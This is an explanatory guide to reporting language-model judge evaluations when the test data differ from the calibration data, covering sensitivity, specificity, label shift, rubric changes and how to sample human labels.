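# What to report when a language-model judge grades data unlike the data it was checked on

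## How a judge's errors distort a score, and what changes when the data change

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the outputs of other models. Researchers also call the judge an "autograder" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to check facts, assess code and spot harmful content, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues estimated that people took about 200 hours to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found that a thousand verdicts from a 2026 language model cost between $0.31 and $7.28.

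*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two common forms of judging. In the first, the judge grades one answer at a time against a rubric (written grading criteria) or an answer key, and the graded model's score is the share of its answers that the judge marks correct. In the second, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question, which gives a win rate. The arithmetic below uses single answers marked correct or incorrect, but it also applies to win rates with "humans prefer answer A" in place of "correct".

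An evaluator measures how often a judge errs by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts the evaluator treats as true, normally given by qualified humans. The estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number should estimate, such as the share of a model's answers that those humans would call correct.

The evaluator's data fall into three groups according to their use:

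- Development data are the items on which the evaluator chose the judge's prompt, rubric or weights and first checked the judge.
- A calibration set holds items with both a reference label and a judge verdict, so the evaluator can count the judge's mistakes.
- Test data are the items whose score the evaluator wants to report. Most of them have a judge verdict and nothing else.

Using the same items for development and calibration tends to make the judge look better than it is, because the evaluator has already tuned the prompt to them. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, ask for separate labelled data when tuning a judge's decision threshold.

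### From verdicts to a score

Take a judge that an evaluator has checked on 200 answers from an old model. Humans labelled 100 of them correct and 100 incorrect, and the judge's verdicts came out like this:

| Reference label | Judge marks correct | Judge marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, here 90/100 or 0.9. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects, here 70/100 or 0.7. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, here 0.6. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

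Now the judge grades 1,000 answers from a new model. Suppose 500 of them are truly correct. The judge accepts 90% of those, which makes 450, and it also lets through 30% of the 500 incorrect ones, another 150. So it marks 600 answers correct, and a model that is right half the time gets a score of 0.60. With θ (theta) for the true share of correct answers and p for the share that the judge marks correct, the same count reads

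p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through an example with these same error rates. The relation is much older than language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. For the judge in the example, it simplifies to p = 0.3 + 0.6θ, so scores range from 0.30 for a model that gets everything wrong to 0.90 for one that gets everything right.

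| True rate θ | Raw score p | Error | Share of accepted answers that are truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.96 |

Raw scores are too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. The break-even point is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. At that rate the judge still misgrades 150 of the 1,000 answers, but the score is correct because the judge wrongly accepts 75 and wrongly rejects 75.

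The 0.6 in front of θ is Youden's J. Collot and colleagues point out that a judge shrinks every true difference between models to J times its size. If one model is truly 10 points better than another, this judge's scores for them will differ by 6 points. If J were 0, all models would get the same score.

Real judges can be far more lopsided than the one in the example. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models check the feedback on those student programs, and most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would give a score of 94.4% to a model whose feedback is valid 92.5% of the time, roughly the average in their data. It would give 87.6% to a model whose feedback is valid only 60% of the time, so a true drop of 32.5 points would appear as a drop of 6.8 points. These rates come from a single task and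 from models from 2025 and earlier, so the lopsidedness matters more than the exact figures.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. That judge agrees with the humans on about 91% of items because few items are invalid and it labels nearly everything "valid". Collot and colleagues describe a safety test with 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke the rules. One judge caught 63 of the 83 and had an accuracy of 0.85. Another caught only 47 but raised fewer false alarms, and its accuracy was 0.90. Anyone choosing by accuracy would take the second judge, although the first has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and is better at separating good models from bad ones. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this weakness because each is calculated from only one class of answers, so it doesn't depend on how common that class is.

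A judge that agrees closely with humans can still lead to false conclusions. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests on uncorrected rating-scale scores found differences between models where none existed. For most agreement measures, this risk stayed high at an agreement of 0.90 and disappeared only above 0.99.

### Two ways the data can change

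This arithmetic assumes that the sensitivity and specificity measured on the old model's answers also hold for the new model's answers. Whether they do depends on how the new answers differ from the old ones.

Under label shift, the share of truly correct answers changes while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a program to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the program flags 5% of patients. If the cause is an outbreak, more people are ill, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. The program then catches the same fraction of the ill and wrongly flags the same fraction of the healthy. Lipton and colleagues prove that any fixed classifier's sensitivity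 and specificity stay the same as long as the inputs within each true class have the same distribution as before.

For the judge in the example, label shift would mean that the new model is right more often, say 80% of the time, while its right answers resemble the old model's right answers and its wrong answers resemble the old model's wrong answers. The raw score would be 0.78, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the old error rates, would still recover the true rate of 0.80. Other figures from the old check would no longer hold. For example, 75% of the answers the judge accepted on the old data were correct. With the same judge, that share would be 96% if the new model were right 90% of the time.

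A difference in the judge's sensitivity or specificity between the calibration set and the test data is more troublesome. Rapid Covid tests have the same problem. *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025), a Cochrane review, puts their average sensitivity at 55.0% in people without symptoms, lower than in people with symptoms. Sensitivity also fell as the amount of virus in the sample fell. Someone who measured a kit's sensitivity on patients with symptoms and then used the same kit to screen a school would miss more infections than expected.

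A language-model judge using one prompt can also have quite different error rates on two models answering the same questions. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade answers by two small models to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Youden's J was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B, and a second judge showed a similar gap. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. On mathematics questions, the same judge's two J values were closer (0.52 and 0.40), and the difference could be due to chance. Two subjects are too few to establish how common such gaps are.

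A judge's error rates can also change because the mix of answers changes, even if it treats each kind of answer as it did before. Say a judge rejects 80% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones. Its specificity is 0.70 on an old model whose wrong answers are half short and half long, but 0.62 on a new model whose wrong answers are 90% long. Lee and colleagues name length and style as factors that could break their assumption of stable judge behaviour.

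We can't distinguish the two kinds of change from the judge's verdicts alone; we also need reference labels on the new answers. Suppose the raw score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Under label shift, this means the true rate rose from 50% to 67%. But the same rise would appear if the true rate had stayed at 50% and the specificity had dropped from 0.7 to 0.5, perhaps because the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive.

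The judge can also change while the answers stay fixed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested different judges on the same sets of answers. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 4-billion one raised the judge's accuracy on one benchmark from 0.463 to 0.617, whereas moving between neighbouring releases of another model, MiniMax, made no reliable difference. No judge was best on all four datasets. Lukassen and colleagues found that changing the layout of a request, but not its wording, altered about 5% of verdicts from models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. It is safest to treat any new combination of model, prompt, rubric and settings as a new judge with its own sensitivity and specificity. Measuring these requires no new human labels, since the new judge can grade the old calibration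 set, but its error rates there may not hold on the test data.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

In measurement science, calibration means first relating an instrument's readings to known standards and then using that relation to turn new readings into results, according to the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Work on language-model judges uses the word for three different things, so a report that says only "we calibrated the judge" could mean any of them.

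The first sense of "calibration" is measuring the judge's error rates on items with reference labels, as in the table of 200 answers. "Calibration set" uses the word in this sense.

The second meaning of "calibration" is mapping the judge's scores onto human scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of language models, which scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts did. The researchers used mainly 300 expert-panel scores to fit a curve that converts jury scores into panel scores and never falls as the jury score rises. The fitting method itself made the average difference from the panel zero. The gap between the best and worst performer also shrank from 29% to 13%, because the curve pushed scores up against the top of the five-point scale. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) and *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also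 use the word for a mapping learned from a small set of human-scored items.

The third concerns confidence. A judge is calibrated in this sense if its "expressed confidence matches" its "empirical accuracy" (*Calibrating LLM Judges*, 2025). For example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Many judges are not calibrated. One model that Lukassen and colleagues tested was 90% sure on average but right in only 67% of cases. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a method for correcting confidence figures, fitted on one task, works on another.

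Success in the third sense is little evidence of success in the first. The judge in the running example was right on 160 of its 200 calibration items. If it reported 80% confidence every time, its confidence would match its accuracy on those items, but it would still give a model that is right half the time a score of 0.60.

### What re-runs can and can't remove

Many judges give different verdicts when they grade the same input twice. Calling the judge several times and taking the average or the majority tends to reduce random error, which the JCGM defines as error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. It doesn't remove systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. If the judge in the example graded the 1,000 answers a hundred times, its average score would settle near 0.60, even though the true score is 0.50.

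For current judges, the systematic part of the error looks larger than the random part. The five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues used as judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on pairs of answers to real user questions, but picked the answer that the dataset lists as better only 72% to 80% of the time. Part of that shortfall may come from the dataset, since some of the "worse" answers may be just as good. When Yang and colleagues took majority votes over repeated runs of the smallest Qwen3 judge on a deliberately tricky benchmark, accuracy rose only from 0.463 with one run to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, because the runs kept making the same mistakes.

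The JCGM vocabulary notes that a correction can remove a systematic error of known size, and for a judge, reference labels are how we learn that size. Re-running the judge also doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from which 1,000 answers the judge graded and which 200 the humans labelled, because only adding more items does that.

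## Describing how the test data differ, and why each difference matters

A report should begin with the claim the evaluator wants to make, because a judge error can invalidate one claim but not another. The claim may be about one model's performance ("the new model gets 50% of these questions right"), a comparison of two models, or a ranking of many.

To report a model's accuracy, the evaluator needs the judge's error rates on that model's answers. Determining which of two models is more accurate requires less information, because error rates that are the same for both models shrink the gap between their scores but keep its direction. Unequal error rates can reverse the gap. Suppose the old model is right 60% of the time and the new model 55%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both models' answers, but its specificity is 0.7 on the old model's answers and only 0.5 on the new model's. The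 old model's raw score is then 0.66 and the new model's is 0.72, so the less accurate model scores higher.

Changing the judge tends to affect models' rankings less than their scores. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), which tests how 27 models assess personality from video, regraded the answers on 200 videos with two other judges. Scores fell by about 0.7 points on average with one and 1.0 with the other, but the drop was general rather than limited to particular models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that three small judges led to the same comparative conclusions on 615 questions, though with only three graded models. Both tests compare judges with each other and not with humans, so they would not reveal an error common to all the judges.

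*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study that had human labels for Indian languages. The judge and the humans agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But the leaderboards built from their verdicts had a Kendall's tau of 0.76, which means they put 88% of model pairs in the same order if there are no ties. The other 12% are probably pairs with similar scores, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to separate.

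The form of judging also matters. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses older models as judges to predict the performance of 16 newer ones. Swapping one judge for another changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.30, while judging answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time reduced it by 0.78. But neither judging in pairs nor claiming only a ranking guarantees a correct order. In Fiedler's MMLU-Pro comparison, the judge's error rates differed enough between two models that the better one ranked lower.

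### Listing the differences

The next thing to report is a list of differences between the test data and the development data. An evaluator can compile most of it without new human labels.

| What may differ | What to record | How to show the size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Source, date, topic and difficulty; whether anyone used them to train the judge or tune its prompt | Share of test questions that also appear in the development data; share of each topic in both sets |
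| Graded models | Name, version, developer and release date; whether the judge comes from the same developer | Accuracy of the old and new models on questions with checkable answers |
| Domain and language | Field, type of task, language | Number of items per domain and language in both sets |
| Length and form of answers | Length, layout, refusals, anything cut off before the judge reads it | Median length in both sets; share of test answers longer than 95% of the development answers |
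| Rubric | Full text of the old and new versions, names of the classes, rule for combining criteria | Share of calibration items whose reference label changes under the new rubric (this needs human labels) |

The evaluator should give counts as well as percentages. If 40% of the test answers are in Spanish but only 3 of the 200 calibration items are, the calibration provides almost no information about how accurately the judge grades that 40%, even if the judge did well overall.

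The size of a difference in the table does not always match the size of the change in the judge's error rates. The evaluator can use the table to decide what to check, but only evidence can show how much each kind of difference matters, and that evidence varies a lot from one kind to the next.

### New questions and stronger models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new questions from that of new models. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems and questions from MMLU-Pro, all with known answers, and sampled 20 answers to each question from each of nine models. The four weaker models got 17% to 26% of their mathematics attempts right, and the five stronger ones got 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. The judge earned credit only if it picked the right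 answer in both orderings of the pair, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The researchers trained three open models as judges, each with three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate good sample verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it a good and a bad verdict on the same pair and teaches it to favour the good one. The third recipe combines the two, and it gave these accuracies on mathematics questions that were absent from training:

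| Judge | Trained on weak models' answers, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Across all three recipes, every judge trained on weak models' answers did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on strong models' answers. Training on strong models' answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The opposite shift caused smaller losses. On weak models' answers, judges trained on strong ones did at most 3.3 points worse than judges trained on weak ones, and a few did better. The losses also depended on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, moving from weak to strong answers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

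Evaluators who only prompt a judge, as many do, should expect this loss too. Before any judge training, the same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the strong mathematics answers, an average of 3.5, compared with 3.6 after training. The weak and strong sets contained the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the loss. A more likely reason is that a stronger model's wrong answers look more like right ones.

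Singh and colleagues also tested their judges on new answers to the questions used in training. Of the 18 judges trained on mathematics, 17 did worse on new questions than on these, and the best judge fell from 81.3% on the training questions to 71.1% on new ones. The untrained models' scores differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so here training caused the drop. Anyone who checks a fine-tuned judge on its training questions will overrate it, even if every answer is new.

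The size of this drop depended on the training recipe. Judges trained with supervised fine-tuning alone lost at most 4.7 points, while those trained with DPO lost between 2.8 and 10.2. The risk of a larger drop is a poor reason to avoid DPO, because the 24-billion-parameter judge, when trained and tested on strong models' answers, scored about 70% on new questions with DPO and 48% without it. No recipe reliably prevented the drop on stronger models' answers. The combined recipe lost 3.2 points with Llama and 6.2 with the larger Mistral model.

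*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern with another kind of judge. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 0.623 to 0.764 on held-out data of the kind it had trained on. On five other benchmarks the change ranged from a gain of 0.060 to a loss of 0.028.

General-purpose judges, too, can do well on one set of questions and worse on another. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 verdicts, some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Even the top judge on a public benchmark therefore still needs to be checked on questions like one's own.

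In safety grading, a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the graded model and the topic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance, although earlier validation had reported high agreement with humans. Under the same test condition, one judge's accuracy was 45% on one model's outputs and 58% on another's. Topic also mattered. Keeping only the 41 requests, out of 100, whose outputs were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. These accuracies do not describe all outputs, because humans labelled only those that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The variation between models and topics is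 still informative, since the same filter applied to all of them.

The report should also record whether a graded model shares a developer with the judge, since this may affect the judge's accuracy. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that each judge's agreement with legal experts was lowest on models from its own provider, but it found no leniency toward those models. An evaluator therefore can't assume the direction of the error and correct for it without measuring it.

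### New domains and languages

A judge that does well on short factual answers may miss most of the important errors in a new kind of task. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in the work of research agents, models that search for evidence and write reports. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, detected 54.5% of the errors in tool use and 47.5% of those in the final reports. Several of the leading models generally found errors in the structure of a tool call more easily than statements the evidence didn't support. A domain with more of the errors that are hard to detect will lower the judge's specificity, so the inventory should break errors down by type wherever a small sample of outputs allows it.

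Easy test items can hide how hard it is to score ordinary answers. For *HandsOnAid* (2026), a first-aid assistant, researchers mixed 45 control answers into the data, such as the reference answer, an unhelpful answer and answers with a deliberately dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control in the right range. On real answers, though, any two judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time. They were within one point of each other 92% to 98% of the time, so the disagreement matters most if the evaluator uses a threshold to turn scores into pass or fail. The controls show that the judges catch blatant failures, but not how often they err on ordinary answers, most of which are neither perfect nor dangerous.

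The evidence is mixed on whether judges do worse in languages with little training data. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3, with lower values for languages with little training data. *M-GATE* (2026) found no such decline. The correlation between the average score of three judges and the average score of three humans was 0.80, 0.77 and 0.78 for its three tiers of languages, ordered from most data to least.

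These results may conflict less than they seem to. Fu and Liu's figure measures how consistent verdicts are across languages, while *M-GATE* measures whether judges and humans order answers similarly within a tier. A judge that gave every Swahili answer one point too many could correlate perfectly with humans in Swahili and still be inconsistent with its own English scores. Averaging three judges also raises the correlation in *M-GATE*, where a single judge and a single human correlated at only about 0.65. *M-GATE* is the more relevant evidence for ranking models within one language, but Fu and Liu's result is more worrying for a claim that a model is worse in Swahili than in English.

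A judge can be consistent in a new language without being accurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. Its markings overlapped well from one run to the next, with an average F1 score of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match). Against human markings in Hausa, its F1 score was 0.08 when passages had to start and end in exactly the same places, and only 0.20 with partial credit.

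New vocabulary is a milder problem because the evaluator can often explain the new terms to the judge. For *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. Short explanations of the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. On a multilingual set with regional terms, the explanations did not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the terms.

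### Longer answers and different styles

Answer length should have its own row in the inventory because a judge may handle short inputs well and long ones badly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests models that return a decision directly, without first writing out reasoning. The strongest can replace a non-reasoning frontier judge on many pairwise tasks, but they were 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6 on long inputs. An evaluator who validated such a judge on one-paragraph answers would not detect this gap before using it on ten-page reports. The evaluator should also record whether the software cuts off long answers, since the judge can't find errors in the missing text.

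Style is harder to measure than length, but *Perception or Prejudice* contains a check that other evaluators can copy when part of each response has a known answer. The graded models first answered a question with a known answer and then wrote a longer response, which the judge scored. The researchers compared the judge's average score when the first answer was right with its average when that answer was wrong. The gap was similar across models, with a standard deviation of 0.27. If the judge had mainly rewarded fluent writing, the gap should have been smaller for the most fluent models. A similar gap for old and new models is reassuring, but it doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

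### A new rubric or definition

Changing the rubric changes what counts as a correct answer, so some of the old reference labels may become wrong. The judge also may not follow the new rubric.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety models, would follow new definitions of safe and unsafe content. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral request for information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions. They changed about 5% on average, and accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

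The judges were about as accurate on the original task without a definition as with one. High agreement with humans under a conventional rubric is therefore weak evidence that the judge is using the rubric. The rubric may just match what the judge learned in training.

The judges could follow instructions in other settings. Most made no mistakes when the definition banned only ball sports, although the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that had nothing to do with sport. When the researchers called the two classes "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the new definitions, though still too few. The class names therefore belong in the report. Accuracy on the original task did not predict which judges would adapt, so an evaluator has to test directly whether a judge adapts.

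In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) looked for the opposite fault, in which a judge reacts to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. They gave judges a safety policy and records of AI agents at work, then rewrote the policy. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's meaning. The researchers also ran the judges several times with the original policy and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between those runs.

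For three of the four small judges, rewriting the policy changed more verdicts than repetition did, by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points on average. Moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front had an effect of 9.1 points on DeepSeek-V3.2, and changing the sentence structure had an effect of 10.4 points on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable judge under this policy but the least stable under a second one, so a judge that is stable under someone else's rubric may not be stable under your own.

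Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, and the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Alloula and colleagues' results. Weng and colleagues' two policies covered the same risks and differed only in a single threshold, and the test deliberately included many borderline cases. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to reverse their treatment of whole topics. Judges seem to follow a changed rubric on doubtful cases but tend to keep firm habits from training, so it would be too strong to say that they ignore rubrics. They can also change too many or too few verdicts, even when the changes are in the right direction. DeepSeek changed 71% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32%, and they can't both be right if they graded similar cases.

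The evaluator can show the size of a rubric change by having humans relabel the calibration items, then comparing how many labels and how many verdicts change. Suppose a stricter rubric turns 30 of the 100 correct answers in the running example into incorrect ones. The judge had accepted 27 of those 30. Under the new rubric, it rejects 10 of the 27 and changes no other verdicts. It now accepts 110 of the 200 answers, although only 70 are correct. Its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.64, and the error in the raw score on these items rises from 10 points to 20.

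A clearer rubric won't necessarily help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the guidelines of three benchmarks without seeing human labels. Five judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with the humans. Agreement also varies by criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly stable agreement among judges on whether a response was a refusal, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Adding a vague criterion to a good rubric can therefore create a problem that the old overall agreement figure doesn't reveal.

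The rule for combining criteria matters even if the criteria stay the same. Say a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets. If the score is the share of criteria met, a perfect answer gets 95% on average. If an answer has to meet all ten criteria to pass, a perfect answer passes only 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. *Legal Research Bench* uses an all-or-nothing rule like this, so its developers chose GPT-5.4, whose errors were more balanced, over a judge with slightly higher agreement. GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false fails for every false pass, while the stricter judges made more than 3.

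### Do newer judges avoid the problem?

Newer judges are less affected by rewriting the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge that Weng and colleagues tested, changed no more verdicts when they rewrote the policy than when they reran the original. About 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases where the rewritten policy meant the same as the original, but ordinary variation between runs could explain those changes.

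A stronger judge can also make different errors instead of fewer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) regraded 120 human-labelled agent episodes with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the errors changed with the judge model and with the information in the prompt. Adding the policy document had no effect on the weaker judge and made the stronger one "stricter, not more discriminating". Strictness alone can change a score substantially. A judge with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 has the same Youden's J as the judge in the running example, but it would give a model that is right half the time a score of 0.40, while the running example's judge would give it 0.60.

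The best judges of late 2026 can match human experts on one form of a task and fall short on another. *sudo L7* (2026) compares them with software engineers on coding work. On individual rubric criteria, each judge agreed with the reference engineer 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). When choosing the better of two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon matched the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and the engineers saw the judges' verdict whenever the judges were unanimous, which may have raised agreement. Even so, readers could not have predicted the gap on pairs from the criterion scores, which were nearly the same for every judge.

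Judging research is harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

In at least one study, a judge stayed accurate when it graded newer models. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models wrote code to predict what would happen to people without an intervention, such as the risk to a child if a welfare agency did not investigate. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the code used an accepted method. On answers from models tested in August 2026, its verdict matched a human label in all 250 cases. The researchers then used the same judge and rubric to grade five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The judge matched the human label on 104 of 105 answers in the main new sample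 and on all 21 in an extra one.

The new answers were very different in quality. When the prompt described the setting in plain language, the share of code with an accepted method rose from just over half to at least 99%. The judge probably stayed reliable because its task was concrete. It only had to identify methods listed in the rubric. Agreement on answers that are nearly all correct does little to test specificity, but the newer models still used the wrong method in about two-thirds of cases when given no guidance, so there were plenty of wrong answers to check. To show that the judge was still reliable on the new answers, the researchers needed a fresh sample labelled by hand, which one of them provided.

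## Collecting human labels from the test data

An old calibration set can't show how the judge grades new answers, so humans have to label some of the test data. Labelling all of it would make the judge unnecessary, but a representative sample of one or two hundred answers can give a rough measurement.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every test answer has the same chance of being selected. In the running example, the judge graded 1,000 answers from the new model. If the evaluator picks 200 of them at random, the sample will differ from the full set only by chance. The first 200 answers in the file could differ in other ways, because someone may have sorted the file by topic.

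A random sample may include very few items from a small group. To prevent this, the evaluator can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the test data into groups, such as languages, and drawing at random within each. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, stratified its sample of 235 school essays by assignment, grade level and demographic group.

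The evaluator can also group answers by the judge's verdict and sample some groups more heavily than others, but the calculation must then account for the sampling rates. Suppose humans label 60 of the 600 accepted answers (one in ten) and 80 of the 400 rejected ones (one in five), and find 45 correct answers in the first group and 10 in the second. Without weighting, 55 of 140 answers are correct, or 39%, and the judge's sensitivity is 45/55, or 0.82. But each accepted answer in the sample represents ten answers and each rejected one represents five, so the sample represents 450 + 50 = 500 correct answers out of 1,000. The weighted estimates are therefore 50% correct, a sensitivity of 0.90, and a specificity of 0.70 instead of the unweighted 0.82. To allow this weighting, the evaluator should record each item's selection probability next to its label.

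Items used to tune the judge's prompt, rubric or threshold don't belong in the sample. Dev and colleagues used DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, to reduce their judge's error on synthetic graded examples. On the real benchmarks, the optimised prompts did worse than a plain rubric in a single call, which Dev and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting. An evaluator who had measured error only on the tuning examples would have chosen the wrong prompt. The sample also becomes development data if the evaluator reads the new labels and then edits the prompt to fix the judge's mistakes, so the edited judge needs a new sample.

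### What accepted answers can't show

Evaluators are often tempted to label only the answers that the judge accepted, perhaps because those are the ones they plan to use. In the running example, labelling all 600 accepted answers would show that 450 are correct, so 75% of acceptances are right. The evaluator would still know nothing about the 400 rejected answers. Each row below is consistent with the same 600 labels:

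| Correct answers among the 400 rejected | True share correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0 |

The new model could be right 45% or 85% of the time. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. It also limits *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where humans labelled only outputs that another judge had flagged.

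Labelling a modest number of rejected answers removes most of the uncertainty. If humans label a random 80 of the 400 rejected answers and find 10 correct, the judge probably missed between 20 and 80 correct answers, a far narrower range than 0 to 400. Labelling only items where two judges disagree leaves a similar gap, because it misses errors that both judges make.

### Who labels, and what they see

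Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, its explanation or the name of the graded model. The judge in the running example disagreed with the humans on 40 of 200 calibration items. If the humans had seen its verdicts and agreed with them on 10 of those 40, its measured accuracy would have risen from 80% to 85% with no change in the judge.

Human errors distort the measurement even when the labellers work blind. Suppose half the answers are correct and a single labeller gets 10% of each class wrong, independently of the judge. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 will then appear to have 0.84 and 0.64, and Youden's J will fall from 0.60 to 0.48. Using the majority label of three such labellers raises J to 0.57. But if the humans and the judge accept the same persuasive wrong answers, the judge will look better than it is, and adding labellers with the same weakness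 won't help.

One label per item can't show how often competent people disagree. In the RAND study, three biologists with doctorates graded each answer in the biology set BioTAQ, and two or three experts graded each school essay. For TwistDNA, which tests whether AI agents can order a DNA sequence, only one of three biologists graded each log, so when the judge and the expert disagree, either could be wrong. When the verdict takes judgement, two labellers per item, with a third to settle disagreements, is a reasonable minimum.

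TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, shows how much work it can take to get labels that people agree on. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four of them to each group of three proposals. The four scored the proposals individually, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. To test the labels, the team compared each pair's labels with the other pair's scores, because comparing two people who had just discussed their scores with each other would have overstated the agreement.

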